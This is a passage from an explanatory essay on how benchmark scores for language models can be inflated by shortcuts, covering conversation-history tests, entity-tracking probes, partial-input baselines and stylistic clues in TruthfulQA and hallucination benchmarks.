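The fall from 15.5 to 15.0 comes from changing only the training data, since both models saw the full conversation at test time. It suggests that the model learned little from the older turns. The actual last-turn-only test compares the first and third rows, where the model lost 1.2 points. The bottom row is the most damaging to the benchmark. Given only the fact, the model kept about 85% of its BLEU score, and the detector didn't flag any of its replies, so a model could do best on this measure of faithfulness by ignoring the user.

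Ghaddar and colleagues conclude that the models ignore the history in training and in use. The table supports the somewhat weaker claim that FaithDial's scores hardly depend on the history. BLEU scores can't be converted into a number of correct replies, because a good reply in different words scores badly and a useless one can share many words with the stored answer. The experiment also didn't measure how many FaithDial items need their history, so the models may have had few chances to use it.

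### Pairs that differ only in the last message

Ghaddar and colleagues built CHARP, a diagnostic set (a small set of items designed so that a known shortcut fails). It has 2,160 items in 1,080 pairs, all adapted from FaithDial. The two items in a pair have the same earlier messages, fact and correct reply. They differ only in the user's last message, which is self-contained in one item and depends on the earlier messages in the other.

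In one pair, the user says early in the conversation that her sister is a baker in France. Her last message asks whether her sister could work in a different country with good opportunities for bakers. The self-contained version adds "other than France". The supplied text gives the number of bakeries in both France and Germany, and the correct reply suggests Germany. The French figure is a distractor, an irrelevant fact that the annotators added and that a model has to leave out. Nearly all the items have a distractor in the same short text as the relevant fact.

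FaithDial's automatic scores differed little between the versions. FLAN-base had a BLEU score of 22.8 on the self-contained items and 22.0 on the others. Human graders found a much larger difference. The table shows the share of replies they judged to answer the user properly, without adding outside information or repeating the irrelevant part of the fact. "Three examples" means the model was not trained on FaithDial and saw three worked examples in its prompt.

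| Model | Preparation | Self-contained | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-base | Trained on FaithDial | 23% | 10% |
| GODEL-base | Trained on FaithDial | 21% | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | Trained on FaithDial | 36% | 27% |
| Llama-2-7B | Three examples | 26% | 13% |
| Mixtral | Three examples | 71% | 64% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | Three examples | 66% | 56% |

The hallucination detector flagged 16% of CHARP's own correct replies, compared with 0.4% of FaithDial's. On the history-dependent items, it flagged only 0.6% of GODEL-base's replies, although human graders accepted just 13% of them, so a model could lower its hallucination rate by giving worse answers. A correct reply in CHARP often draws on something the user said, such as the sister's job, and a detector given only the fact cannot recognise that reply as supported. Ghaddar and colleagues also think that the detector relies too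 much on shared words.

The human grades are weaker evidence that the models' main problem was ignoring history. FLAN-base failed on 77% of the items that didn't need history. Its failure rate was 13 points higher on items that did, and GODEL-base's was 8 points higher. These differences are large relative to the models' low scores, but most of each model's failure rate was already present on the self-contained items. Ghaddar and colleagues had included those items as a control, and wrote that poor results on them would suggest a change of domain or task.

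The distractor probably explains much of that change. FaithDial trained models to restate the supplied fact, while CHARP requires them to pick out the relevant half. In both versions, 69% of FLAN-base's replies either repeated the whole fact or gave only the irrelevant half. Choosing the right half requires using the user's latest message, and these replies suggest that the model made little use even of that.

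One kind of error, however, was more common in items that depended on the history. FLAN-base's responses denied knowledge of the answer and then gave the fact anyway in 14% of the history-dependent items, compared with 3% of the self-contained ones. FaithDial's guidelines called for this kind of response when the fact didn't fit the question. The model seems to have treated questions it could have answered from the earlier messages as unanswerable.

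Ghaddar and colleagues also argue that training on FaithDial makes models lose the ability to use a conversation. The results for Llama-2-7B don't support this very well. The model gave more correct replies after the training than it did untrained and prompted with three examples, and the gap between the two kinds of item was smaller, 9 points instead of 13. The training clearly changed the kind of mistake the model made. The trained version restated the whole fact or the wrong half in more than half of its replies, while the untrained version mostly added outside information or hallucinated.

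### CHARPEVAL

Human grading is slow and expensive, so the same group turned CHARP into a multiple-choice test, *CHARPEVAL* (Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues, 2025). For each item, annotators wrote five wrong replies to go with the correct one. One uses the irrelevant part of the supplied fact. The others are a stock phrase, such as "The best thing since sliced bread," and true statements from outside the supplied fact, including general facts about the things mentioned. The experimenters calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the six replies as the next message, so the model doesn't have to write a reply or name an option. It gets credit if the correct reply has the highest probability. Guessing would score 16.7%.

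These are the results for some of the models, without worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | Self-contained | History-dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1% | 48.3% |
| Mixtral 52B | 46.7% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 46.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3% | 41.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 29.7% | 27.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, without instruction training | 11.4% | 10.4% |

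The best scores with worked examples were 51.7% and 49.8%. These models are all from 2023 or 2024, and the study excluded closed models and models above 72 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how current systems would do.

The columns are almost the same. If the main difficulty were retaining the conversation, the right-hand column should be clearly lower. The models may have recovered the missing detail from the history without trouble and failed for some other reason, or they may have made little use of the detail wherever it was.

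The pattern of errors favours the second explanation. On the history-dependent items, Qwen2.5 72B preferred the correct reply 48% of the time and the irrelevant half of the fact 33% of the time. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the irrelevant half more often than the correct reply, 48% to 41%. When these models chose one of the two supplied facts, they did little better than chance, and the self-contained items mostly showed similar errors. CHARPEVAL is therefore a hard test, but a low score is poor evidence that a model has trouble using the conversation history.

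The scoring rule may also make the models look worse than they are. A model can assign a higher probability to a fluent but irrelevant sentence than to the stored reply and still write a good reply. Human graders accepted 64% of Mixtral's written replies to the history-dependent items in CHARP. The two tests differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but a multiple-choice score below 50% probably understates what such a model can do in conversation.

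### Controlling how much the history matters

Other researchers decide in advance how many items should depend on the conversation. The travel benchmark in *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025) has 500 single-turn and 500 multi-turn requests. To label them, the researchers ran an AI agent several times on each request. They labelled a request single-turn if the agent finished without a follow-up question in at least four runs, and multi-turn if it asked one in every run. The labels therefore depend on the agent's habits. If it guesses the user's budget instead of asking, an incomplete request may be labelled single-turn.

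Benchmark builders can also deliberately write questions that depend on earlier messages. In *MTR-SUITE*, Ruan, Abudula and colleagues (2026) generated conversations with language models and had one of the models add pronouns and leave words out, as people do when they talk. When they rewrote the resulting questions to be explicit and self-contained, search systems found 20–40% more of the relevant documents among their top five results. So the questions clearly needed their context, although a model can often supply what is missing by copying a name from an earlier message.

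By contrast, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) made every user message self-contained in TurnWiseEval, the benchmark from *TURNWISE*. Each conversation ends with a request from AlpacaEval, an existing set of single-message requests, and the earlier messages are about related topics. In one version of the test, a judge model compares a model's reply at the end of the conversation with the same model's reply to the request alone. A score of 50% means the judge preferred each about equally often.

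GPT-5.2 scored 47.6%, GPT-4.1 42.0% and GPT-5 Chat 40.2%. Of the ten models tested, only Qwen 3 8B scored above 50%, at 53.2%. A program that deleted everything but the latest message before passing it to the model would score about 50%, beating nine of the ten. Graf and colleagues wanted to know whether a conversation makes replies worse, separately from whether the model can do the task, so this isn't a mistake in the design. But their benchmark is about "multi-turn capabilities", and anyone who takes that to include remembering what the user said will misread the scores.

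These results also show that earlier messages affect models' answers even when the models could ignore them. *KnowMT-Bench* (2025) provides more direct evidence. It kept the final question the same and replaced the previous turn with something correct but unrelated, then with something wrong and unrelated, and finally with something wrong and related. The answers became less factual at each step. Replacing the history is a useful addition to deleting it because it can reveal that earlier messages make a model's answers worse.

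### Information spread over several messages

If most items in a benchmark stand alone, a good score is weak evidence of how well a model handles conversations in which the user explains a task bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) call the usual design episodic because each turn is a subtask that could be graded by itself. They argue that this design overestimates what models can do.

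"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" takes instructions from existing benchmarks for six tasks, including programming, database queries and school mathematics, and splits each one into pieces. In one mathematics problem, the user first says that a friend has sold his home and asks about the profit. The price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value follow in later messages. A second language model plays the user and reveals at most one piece per turn. A model can't solve these items from the latest message alone because it also needs the information in earlier ones.

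Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 of these conversations with 15 models. Scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received the original instruction in one message. GPT-4.1 fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 91.7 to 70.7 on mathematics. Models kept 95.1% of their original score when they got all the pieces as a list in a single message, so rewording doesn't explain the drop. The scoring favoured the long conversations, since a model could answer after every turn and got credit for its best attempt.

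In another experiment, the user repeated all the earlier pieces in every new message, so the final message was enough to solve the task, as it is in an episodic benchmark. Scores improved but were still lower than when the user gave the whole task in a single message, which suggests that losing information from earlier messages was only part of the problem.

The remaining difference was the model's own earlier replies. Laban and colleagues found that models tend to propose a full solution too soon, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on that first attempt. Results also varied much more from run to run. For the same instruction, the gap between a model's good runs (90th percentile) and bad runs (10th percentile) averaged about 50 points. Scores on the good runs fell by only 16%, so the models could often do the task in conversation, but not reliably.

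The simulated conversations are artificial in ways that could bias the result in either direction. Real users don't give one requirement per message, and the models weren't told that more information was coming, although telling them raised scores by only about 1%. On the other hand, the simulated user never gives up and always provides everything in the end. Splitting the instructions into fewer pieces didn't help much, since the two models tested this way already did far worse with two pieces than with one. But that experiment used unusually complex instructions, so performance might drop less on simpler requests.

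Researchers have since extended the last-turn-only test to assistants that search for information. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) gives the search tool either the user's latest message or all the user's messages so far, while the model sees the whole conversation in both cases. This makes it possible to distinguish failures where the search lacked the necessary words from failures where the model had the evidence and didn't use it.

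Newer models do well on some conversation tests, at least when the conversations are short. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) reports results for 13 models that handle images, and in some cases sound, on a benchmark called ReTurn, which divides the final requests into four groups by how they depend on the earlier conversation. On open questions after a short conversation, Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash got 91.1% right overall. It scored between 94% and 95% in three of the groups, but only 80.6% in the fourth, called "Rebind".

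## How much of a score on tracking changes came from items with nothing to track?

Recipes, like conversations, can require a reader to combine earlier information with later information. If a recipe says to whisk four eggs in a bowl and then pour half of the mixture into a pan, the reader has to start from the four eggs and apply the change to work out what is left in the bowl. Researchers use the term entity tracking for the ability to follow the state of things as a text describes changes to them. In 2021, two language models scored about 75% on a test of entity tracking. Two years later, other researchers split the result by type of item and found that the models had almost no success on the items that required combining earlier information with later changes.

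### Seven beakers

The test used Alchemy, a dataset that Long, Pasupat and Liang (2016) introduced in *Simpler Context-Dependent Logical Forms via Model Projections*. They built it to train programs to carry out instructions that depend on context, such as "mix it", rather than to test language models. A program generated a row of beakers of coloured liquid and a series of five changes. Each change poured one beaker into another, drained a beaker or mixed its contents, and crowd workers described the changes. The program was more likely to pick beakers it had just used, to encourage workers to write "it" instead of "beaker 2". This probably left more of the other beakers untouched.

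Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, added a written list of what each of the seven beakers contained at the start. They trained the language models BART and T5 to predict the next instruction. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a fact from a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text). The probe, rather than the language model, had to name the amount and colour of liquid in one beaker, using the activations for the words that described that beaker's starting contents. These activations can also reflect the later instructions, because the part of BART and T5 that produces them processes the whole text at once. An item is one beaker at one point in the instructions, and the probe got 75.0% of items right for BART and 75.5% for T5.

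*Entity Tracking in Language Models* (Kim and Schuster, 2023) gives an example of how much these items can differ. Beaker 1 has one unit of green liquid, beaker 2 has two of red and beaker 3 has three of red. The instructions are to pour the last red beaker into beaker 1 and then mix. Beaker 2 is unchanged, so its answer is in the starting list. Beaker 3 is now empty, whatever it held before. Only beaker 1, which now holds four units of brown, requires combining the starting contents with a change.

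### Re-scoring by type of item

Each instruction changes at most two of the seven beakers, so at least five are unchanged after the first instruction. The table shows how the items divide, based on the shares Kim and Schuster report.

| State of the beaker | Share of items |
|---|---|
| Same as at the start, not empty | 55.2% |
| Empty at the start and still (or again) empty | 7.5% |
| Emptied by the instructions | 24.9% |
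| Changed and not empty | 12.4% |

Kim and Schuster count an item as trivial if the beaker is in its starting state (62.7% of items) or empty (32.4%). Beakers that were empty at the start and are empty now belong to both groups and make up 7.5% of items, so trivial items total 87.6%. The remaining 12.4% require combining the starting state with the later changes.

The probe was right on 86.8% of the trivial items and 3.1% of the others. Weighting each accuracy by its share of the items gives back roughly the published score:

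0.876 × 86.8 + 0.124 × 3.1 ≈ 76.4%

The items that best fit the description "tracking changes" contributed about 0.4 points of this total. A program that always chose correctly between "same as at the start" and "empty" would score 87.6% without working out a new mixture, so we can't tell from a score of 75% whether a model can do that.

Li and colleagues themselves reported that always answering "same as at the start" would score 62.7%, and that a probe on an untrained network scored 64.9%. In their error analysis for BART, the probe was wrong on 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. All its wrong answers were either the beaker's starting state or "empty".

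Together, the two papers' figures suggest that the probe got about 80% of the emptied beakers right, so "trivial" is slightly harsh. A rule that always gives the same answer can't do well on both unchanged and emptied beakers, so the activations must have held some information about which beakers the instructions had emptied. Finding "the last red beaker" can also take some tracking if earlier instructions have changed the colours. The probe's results are reasonable evidence that the models connected instructions with the right beakers, but not that they could work out what a beaker contained after a pour.

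The scoring rule helped to hide this because it gave credit for every beaker that nobody had touched. Li and colleagues' headline figure was the 75%, but they also reported how often the probe got all seven beakers right at once, which was 7.6% of the time for BART and 14.3% for T5. The "same as at the start" rule scores zero by that measure.

### What the 3.1% leaves open

The reanalysis doesn't settle whether BART and T5 could track changes. Kim and Schuster say that the result could be due to either the test or a real lack of the ability.

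One reason for doubt is that the probe was deliberately simple and could read only information that a linear classifier can pick out. Li and colleagues also trained BART's decoder, the part that writes text, to state the contents of all the beakers from the same kind of activations. It got 53.5% of whole states right, compared with 7.6% for the probe. The decoder may have done some of the tracking itself, but it scored zero with an untrained network, so it probably relied on information that training had put into the activations.

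The hard items also required adding up units of liquid and knowing that red and green make brown, so a model could track every pour and still give the wrong answer.

Li and colleagues had other evidence, with similar weaknesses. On TextWorld, a text-based game, the probe for T5 was right about 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects. But many facts, such as which room a chest of drawers was in, were the same in every game, and Kim and Schuster found that always giving the most common answer scored 88.5%. In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced part of a model's activations with activations from a text in which an instruction had drained a different beaker. The model then tended to write instructions that made sense if both beakers were empty. This shows that the activations affected what the model wrote, which a probe can't show. But the instruction always drained the beaker completely,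 so the effect may have come from the word "drain" rather than a record of the beaker's contents.

### Seven boxes

Kim and Schuster therefore built a new test. A text lists the objects in seven numbered boxes, then describes up to 12 operations that put objects in, take them out or move them between boxes. It ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 6 contains", and the model has to name exactly the right objects. There is no arithmetic or colour mixing. They followed four design rules, each aimed at a different shortcut:

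- **The answers shouldn't follow patterns that are common in ordinary text.** A model may know that eggs usually end up in a bowl, but it has no such expectation about whether a brain is in Box 4 or Box 5.
- **No single word or phrase should settle the answer.** The operations name particular objects, and none of them simply empties a box as "drain" empties a beaker.
- **Any examples the model sees should share few words with the test items.** In one version the examples talk about boxes, while the test items use other objects and phrases such as "place it into Container C".
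- **A model shouldn't be able to copy the answer to a similar example and change the names.** No starting arrangement in the test has the same number of objects in each box as one in the training data.

Some boxes still go unchanged under these rules, because each operation affects at most two of the seven. Kim and Schuster therefore reported accuracy separately for changed and unchanged boxes, and by the number of operations that had affected the box. They also compared the models with a program that picks up to three objects at random from those mentioned in the same clauses as the box.

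Most of the models they tested in 2023 did badly. Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, mostly repeated the starting contents, so it scored high on unchanged boxes and near zero on changed ones. The original GPT-3 did much the same. Only GPT-3.5 consistently beat the random program on changed boxes, and it was right more than a quarter of the time even after seven operations on the same box. Wording the test differently from the examples made little difference to its accuracy. GPT-3.5 had more trouble when an operation moved "the contents" of a box without naming them, and its accuracy there fell quickly towards the random program's as the number of operations grew.

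Kim and Schuster also trained T5 on the task, using the model size that had done best in the beaker study. It reached near-perfect accuracy on new arrangements described in the same way. After training on texts with at most two operations, it was still right more than 45% of the time on longer texts. Its accuracy fell sharply when the test used different wording, so its learning depended partly on the phrasing. Even so, a model that had got almost nothing right on the hard beaker items could learn to combine several changes.

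### Training on code

GPT-3.5 had been trained on a lot of code, and writing code requires keeping track of the values of variables. Kim, Schuster and Toshniwal (2024), in *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models*, tested whether training on code improves tracking by comparing open models with versions that developers had trained further on code. The code-trained versions did better on boxes whose contents had changed in the DeepSeek family and the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 models, but the gains were small for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and for Gemma. Extra training on mathematics gave no consistent benefit, but most of the mathematics datasets were far smaller than the code datasets, so the comparison doesn't establish that code helps more than mathematics.

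In a small example from the same study, the total score ranks two models in the wrong order. FLoat is a version of Llama 7B with extra training in arithmetic.

| Model | All boxes | Boxes no operation affected | Boxes at least one operation affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 28.7% | 97.9% | 4.3% |
| FLoat 7B | 27.6% | 89.3% | 5.9% |

Llama has the higher total because it is better at copying the starting list. FLoat is better on the boxes that changed, but only by a tiny margin, and neither model beat the random program on them. Both models therefore failed to track changes, although their totals of about 28% make them look considerably better.

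### A shortcut in the boxes

The boxes task also has a shortcut. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that models update a record of all the boxes as they read. Just before Code Llama 13B answered, probes could detect whether an object was in the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy (chance is about 50%). Other probes, for which box each mentioned object was in, scored below 30% (chance is about 12%). The model seems to gather the relevant information all at once, after it reads which box the question is about.

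I wouldn't call that a shortcut, since a person with the text in front of them might do the same. The way the models handled removal is more of a problem. When told to remove an object from a box, they marked the object as gone from everywhere. This always gives the right answer in the boxes task, because no object appears in more than one box. Tang and colleagues, who include Kim and Schuster, wrote three kinds of item where this method gives the wrong answer. The table shows how often the models wrongly left the object out.

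| Item | Code Llama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Boxes 0 and 3 each have a pill, and the text removes the one in Box 0 | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach from one box, then puts it in another | 62% | 1% |

The hat items are a little unfair, since a reader could reasonably assume that the writer got the box number wrong. The pill items don't have this problem. Tang and colleagues also erased the removal mark from the models' activations in cases where the models had failed, and the pill came back in almost three quarters of them, which is good evidence that the mark was causing the mistake. The larger model did better on all three kinds of item and rarely failed on the peach items.

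### Stories and software

The boxes task may also underestimate models, because its texts read more like a program than a story. In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) used short stories in which someone tidies a room, moving things such as a key or a postcard between a bag, a box, a basket and a drawer. People read each story for up to 40 seconds and then had 15 seconds to say where an object had ended up. They were right 75.3% of the time when they had to name the place and 79.3% when they chose between two. Their accuracy fell as the number of objects and moves grew. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, both from 2024, were close to perfect at every level of difficulty.

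Much smaller models did well too. The researchers tested these by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to a continuation with the right place than to one with a wrong place. A model with 410 million parameters reached the human level on this measure. Replacing the objects with made-up words changed accuracy by at most 3 points, so the models weren't relying on where keys or postcards usually go.

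The result is strong evidence that models can follow an object to its latest place, but weaker evidence that they can combine changes. In all the example stories in the paper, the last sentence that names the object also says where it ends up, so a reader could answer correctly from that sentence alone. An object's place depends only on its last move, whereas the contents of a box in the earlier task can depend on several operations. The time limits were meant to capture ordinary reading, so the study doesn't show how well people would do if they could go back and check.

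Newer models can still show a large gap between items with and without changes. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven leading models of early 2026 a piece of software's current records, a command and the code that carries it out, and asked them to predict the records afterwards. In 100 of the 400 items, the command changed nothing. All seven models averaged at least 99% on these items. DeepSeek-V3.2, without step-by-step reasoning, got all 100 right but only about 11% of the other 300. Its total score was 33%, and three quarters of its correct answers came from items where nothing changed. With reasoning switched on, models scored 39% to 43.5% overall and 19% to 25% on the items with changes.

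The low scores on those items may partly reflect the scoring. Liu and colleagues required an exact match with the records that the real software produced, and the software could use information that the model didn't have, such as the current time. If a command saves that time in a record, even a model that understands the code perfectly can't predict the result. This would lower scores mainly on the items where something changes.

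## What can be answered with the question, passage or image removed?

Kim and Schuster could split the beaker score because they knew which items were trivial. Often nobody knows, but a partial-input test is one way to find out. It hides part of the input, such as sentence A of an inference item or the earlier messages of a conversation. Researchers have also hidden questions, passages, photographs and videos, and a program could still find a large share of the answers on several well-known benchmarks.

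### Running the test

*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes how to test a benchmark with part of its input removed. The experimenter chooses which part to keep, removes the rest from every training and test item, trains a new model on the shortened training items, and measures its accuracy on the shortened test items. What to remove depends on the ability the benchmark claims to measure. In a test of visual understanding, it is the picture. In a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it is usually the question, which leaves only the answer choices (a choices-only test).

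Many recent benchmarks have no training items, so an experimenter can either prompt an existing language model with the shortened items or use cross-validation. Cross-validation divides the test items into equal groups called folds, usually five. A classifier trains on four folds and answers the fifth, and the experimenter repeats this with a new classifier until every fold has been answered, so that no classifier answers an item it trained on.

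Training a model to answer without seeing the question can raise its score well above what prompting alone achieves. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave a small language model, Qwen3-4B, only the options from MMLU-Pro, an exam with ten options per question. It scored 23% when prompted and 41% after they trained it on the options of other items. A prompted model has to rely on what it already knows, while a trained one can also learn patterns peculiar to the benchmark, such as a tendency for the right option to be the longest.

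Related items should stay in the same fold. If ten questions about one video are spread over several folds, a classifier can learn facts about the video from some and use those facts on the others. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, measured this on VSI-Bench, a set of questions about videos of rooms. A simple classifier that never saw the videos scored 43.0 with randomly chosen folds and 38.8 when all the questions about a scene were in the same fold. Brown and colleagues also warn that if a classifier uses statistics from the answer key, such as the average size of a dishwasher, those statistics must not include the answer to the item under test. To check, an experimenter can shuffle the answers in the held-out fold and confirm that none of the classifier's inputs change.

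The result then needs to be compared with chance and with always giving the most common answer. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier to label each option in OpenBookQA, a four-option science test, as right or wrong. It was correct 75.0% of the time, the same as a program that labels every option as wrong.

For this reason they prefer AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two wrong answers get 0.6 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A classifier with no information gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1, whatever the proportion of right answers. On OpenBookQA the AUC was 0.542, barely better than chance.

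### Correcting for guesses

Accuracies on tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare, because guessing contributes more to some than to others. Suppose that a clue settles the answer for a share s of the items and that the classifier guesses blindly on the rest. With k options, it gets 1/k of its guesses right, so its accuracy p is

p = s + (1 − s)/k

Solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

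An accuracy of 83% on two options therefore corresponds to (0.83 − 0.5)/0.5, or 66% of the items. The table applies the formula to some of Chandak and colleagues' choices-only results from trained classifiers.

| Benchmark | Options | Accuracy from options alone | Share of items after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 83% | 66% |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 51% | 46% |
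| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 34% | 27% |
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 19% |

MMLU and MMLU-Pro look about equally exposed before the correction, but after it the share for MMLU-Pro is nearly twice as large. GPT-4 Turbo wrote additional wrong options for MMLU-Pro, which made blind guessing less successful but seem to have made the right option easier to recognise. Chandak and colleagues suspect that model-written options are a general problem. Their classifier scored 61% on an imitation of MMLU in which a language model had written all the questions and options.

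The correction for guessing assumes that the classifier either identifies the right answer or guesses among all the options, which is rarely true. If it can rule out two wrong options out of four on every item and guesses between the other two, it scores 50% on average. The formula converts this to 33% of items answered without guessing, even though the classifier guessed on every item. The corrected score is useful for comparing tests, but it doesn't measure how many items the classifier can answer without guessing.

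Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, use a measure that takes partial certainty into account. V stands for a family of models, such as all the versions of BERT that training could produce. The V-usable information in an input X about an answer Y is the drop in the family's uncertainty when it sees the input:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

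A model's uncertainty on one item is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. A probability of 1 gives zero bits, 1/2 gives one bit and 1/4 gives two. H is the average uncertainty over all items for the best model in the family. In practice, researchers train one copy of the model on the inputs and another on blank inputs, then compare the two on new items.

On a true-or-false test with equal numbers of each answer, a model that sees none of the input can do no better than give each answer a probability of 1/2, so its uncertainty is one bit per item. If the model then sees part of the input, and that part contains a word that gives the answer away in half of the items and no clue in the rest, its uncertainty falls to zero on the items with the word and stays at one bit on the others. The average uncertainty is now 0.5 bits, so the partial input holds 0.5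 bits of usable information per item out of a possible one.

Suppose a second test has a weak clue in every item. The model always gives its preferred answer a probability of 75%, and that answer is right three times in four. Accuracy is 75% on both tests, or 50% after correcting for guessing. But the average uncertainty on the second test is 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81 bits, so the partial input provides only 0.19 bits of information about the answer. The measure therefore distinguishes a test in which the partial input reveals half of the answers from one in which it gives a weak clue to every answer.

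For SNLI, Ethayarajh and colleagues measured how much information BERT could use from each part of the input. Averaged over the three labels, both sentences together provided about 1.19 bits, sentence B alone provided 0.57, and sentence A alone provided almost none. Roughly half of the usable information was therefore in B, which agrees with the earlier estimate, from a much simpler classifier, that clues were enough to answer about half of the items. Shuffling the words in both sentences still left 1.11 bits, so the test apparently requires very little grammar.

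A dataset isn't always flawed when part of the input reveals much about the label. In a dataset for detecting hate speech, the full posts gave BERT 0.724 bits of usable information about the label. When Ethayarajh and colleagues deleted everything except 50 potentially offensive words, mostly slurs, 0.490 bits remained. Slurs are evidence of hate speech, so a detector should use them. But a high score on such a dataset is weak evidence that a model can recognise hatred in polite language.

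### TruthfulQA

TruthfulQA (2021) asks questions that people often get wrong because of a misconception, such as what happens if you swallow watermelon seeds. Models were meant to answer in their own words. To help with grading, the benchmark included several right and wrong answers for each question, many of them paraphrases of each other to cover what a model might say.

The makers also offered a multiple-choice version, which reused the stored answers and had one right option and four or five wrong ones. They scored it by the probability a model assigned to each answer separately. Later users found it simpler to show a model all the options at once and ask it to pick one. The model could then compare the options, so paraphrases that had been harmless in a grading key became a clue.

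*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025), by the researcher Alex Turner, describes two rules for choosing an answer on TruthfulQA without seeing the question. The first eliminates any option that implies another. If only one option can be right, "about smoking weed" and "about smoking marijuana" must both be wrong. The second picks the odd one out, such as "nothing happens" in a list of disasters. Together the rules could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy on the questions Turner analysed. A Gemini model that applied them without seeing the questions got about two thirds right. The 79.6% figure depends on a person's judgement of which options imply each other, and Turner has since said it may be slightly too high.

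*New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* (Evans, Chua and Lin, 2025) is a reply from the benchmark's makers. It cuts each question to one right and one wrong option, so there is no odd one out. They chose the wrong options by hand to express the misconception and, where possible, to match the right answer in format and length. Nearly all the models they tested scored higher on this version than on the old one, so they concluded that the extra options had not helped models much. The comparison would probably miss moderate use of clues in the old options, because blind guessing scores 50% with two options and about 20% with five.

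Six months later, Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the answer options of the new version, and it scored 83% without seeing the questions. This is the most quoted result about TruthfulQA's shortcuts, but it is hard to interpret because some options can be judged true or false without the question. For example, the options for the watermelon question are that the seeds pass through your digestive system and that you grow watermelons in your stomach. A model that recognises the true option here is using the right ability, since the benchmark is meant to measure whether a model can tell truth from popular falsehood. Some unknown part of the 83% must come from items like this.

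Namjoo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by using a classifier with no factual knowledge. Its only inputs are six numbers for each answer: whether the answer opens with a negation, how many negations it has, how much it hedges (with words like "probably"), how many words it has, how varied those words are, and their average length. They trained it on the two-option version, keeping both answers to a question in the same fold, and had it label each of the 1,580 answers as true or false. It was right 68.9% of the time, with an AUC of 0.715.

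Most of this predictive signal comes from negation. A quarter of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the AUC falls to 0.592. Like "nobody" in SNLI, "nothing" predicts the label. It indicates a true answer because so many of the questions ask what terrible thing will happen if you do something harmless.

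Namjoo and colleagues note that when a question rests on a misconception, a negative answer is often right, so the classifier's preference for negations and hedges reflects something real about the subject. A person who doubts every old wives' tale would also do well on TruthfulQA, and that kind of doubt is arguably part of being truthful. But the preference helps only on this sort of question. On 131 new pairs about ordinary facts, which a language model wrote without regard to style, the classifier chose the true answer 59.5% of the time. On another 131 pairs, written so that the false answers had the negations and hedges, it was wrong every time.

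The web page for *Judging by the Cover* adds that 68.9% is higher than the scores of 16 of the 18 models on one public TruthfulQA leaderboard in September 2026. This shows that a classifier can reach scores in the leaderboard's range using style alone. The comparison is less damaging than it sounds, though, because the models were answering questions and the classifier was sorting answers.

### The same six features on other benchmarks

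The audit covered 13 other benchmarks. These are some of the results, with the part of each item that the classifier's six numbers described:

| Benchmark | Text the features came from | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Answer | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Answer | 0.821 |
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | Answer | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Sentence B | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Sentence B | 0.591 |
| VitaminC | Claim, without the evidence | 0.550 |
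| BoolQ | Question, without the passage | 0.525 |

HaluEval QA tests whether a model can recognise hallucinated answers. The hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3, so a model can do very well by calling long answers false. Removing the features for length and word variety lowers a classifier's AUC to 0.544. HaluBench has the same fault because it took 10,000 of its 14,900 test items from HaluEval QA. On those items, the classifier's AUC is 0.971.

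In MedHallu, the right answer is the conclusion of a medical paper and a language model wrote the wrong one. Word count alone separates the two with an AUC of 0.710, so length explains less here than in the other benchmark. In both benchmarks, the right and wrong answers come from different sources with different styles. Someone building a hallucination test can hardly avoid model-written text, but could have a model rewrite the accurate answers too.

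### Hidden passages

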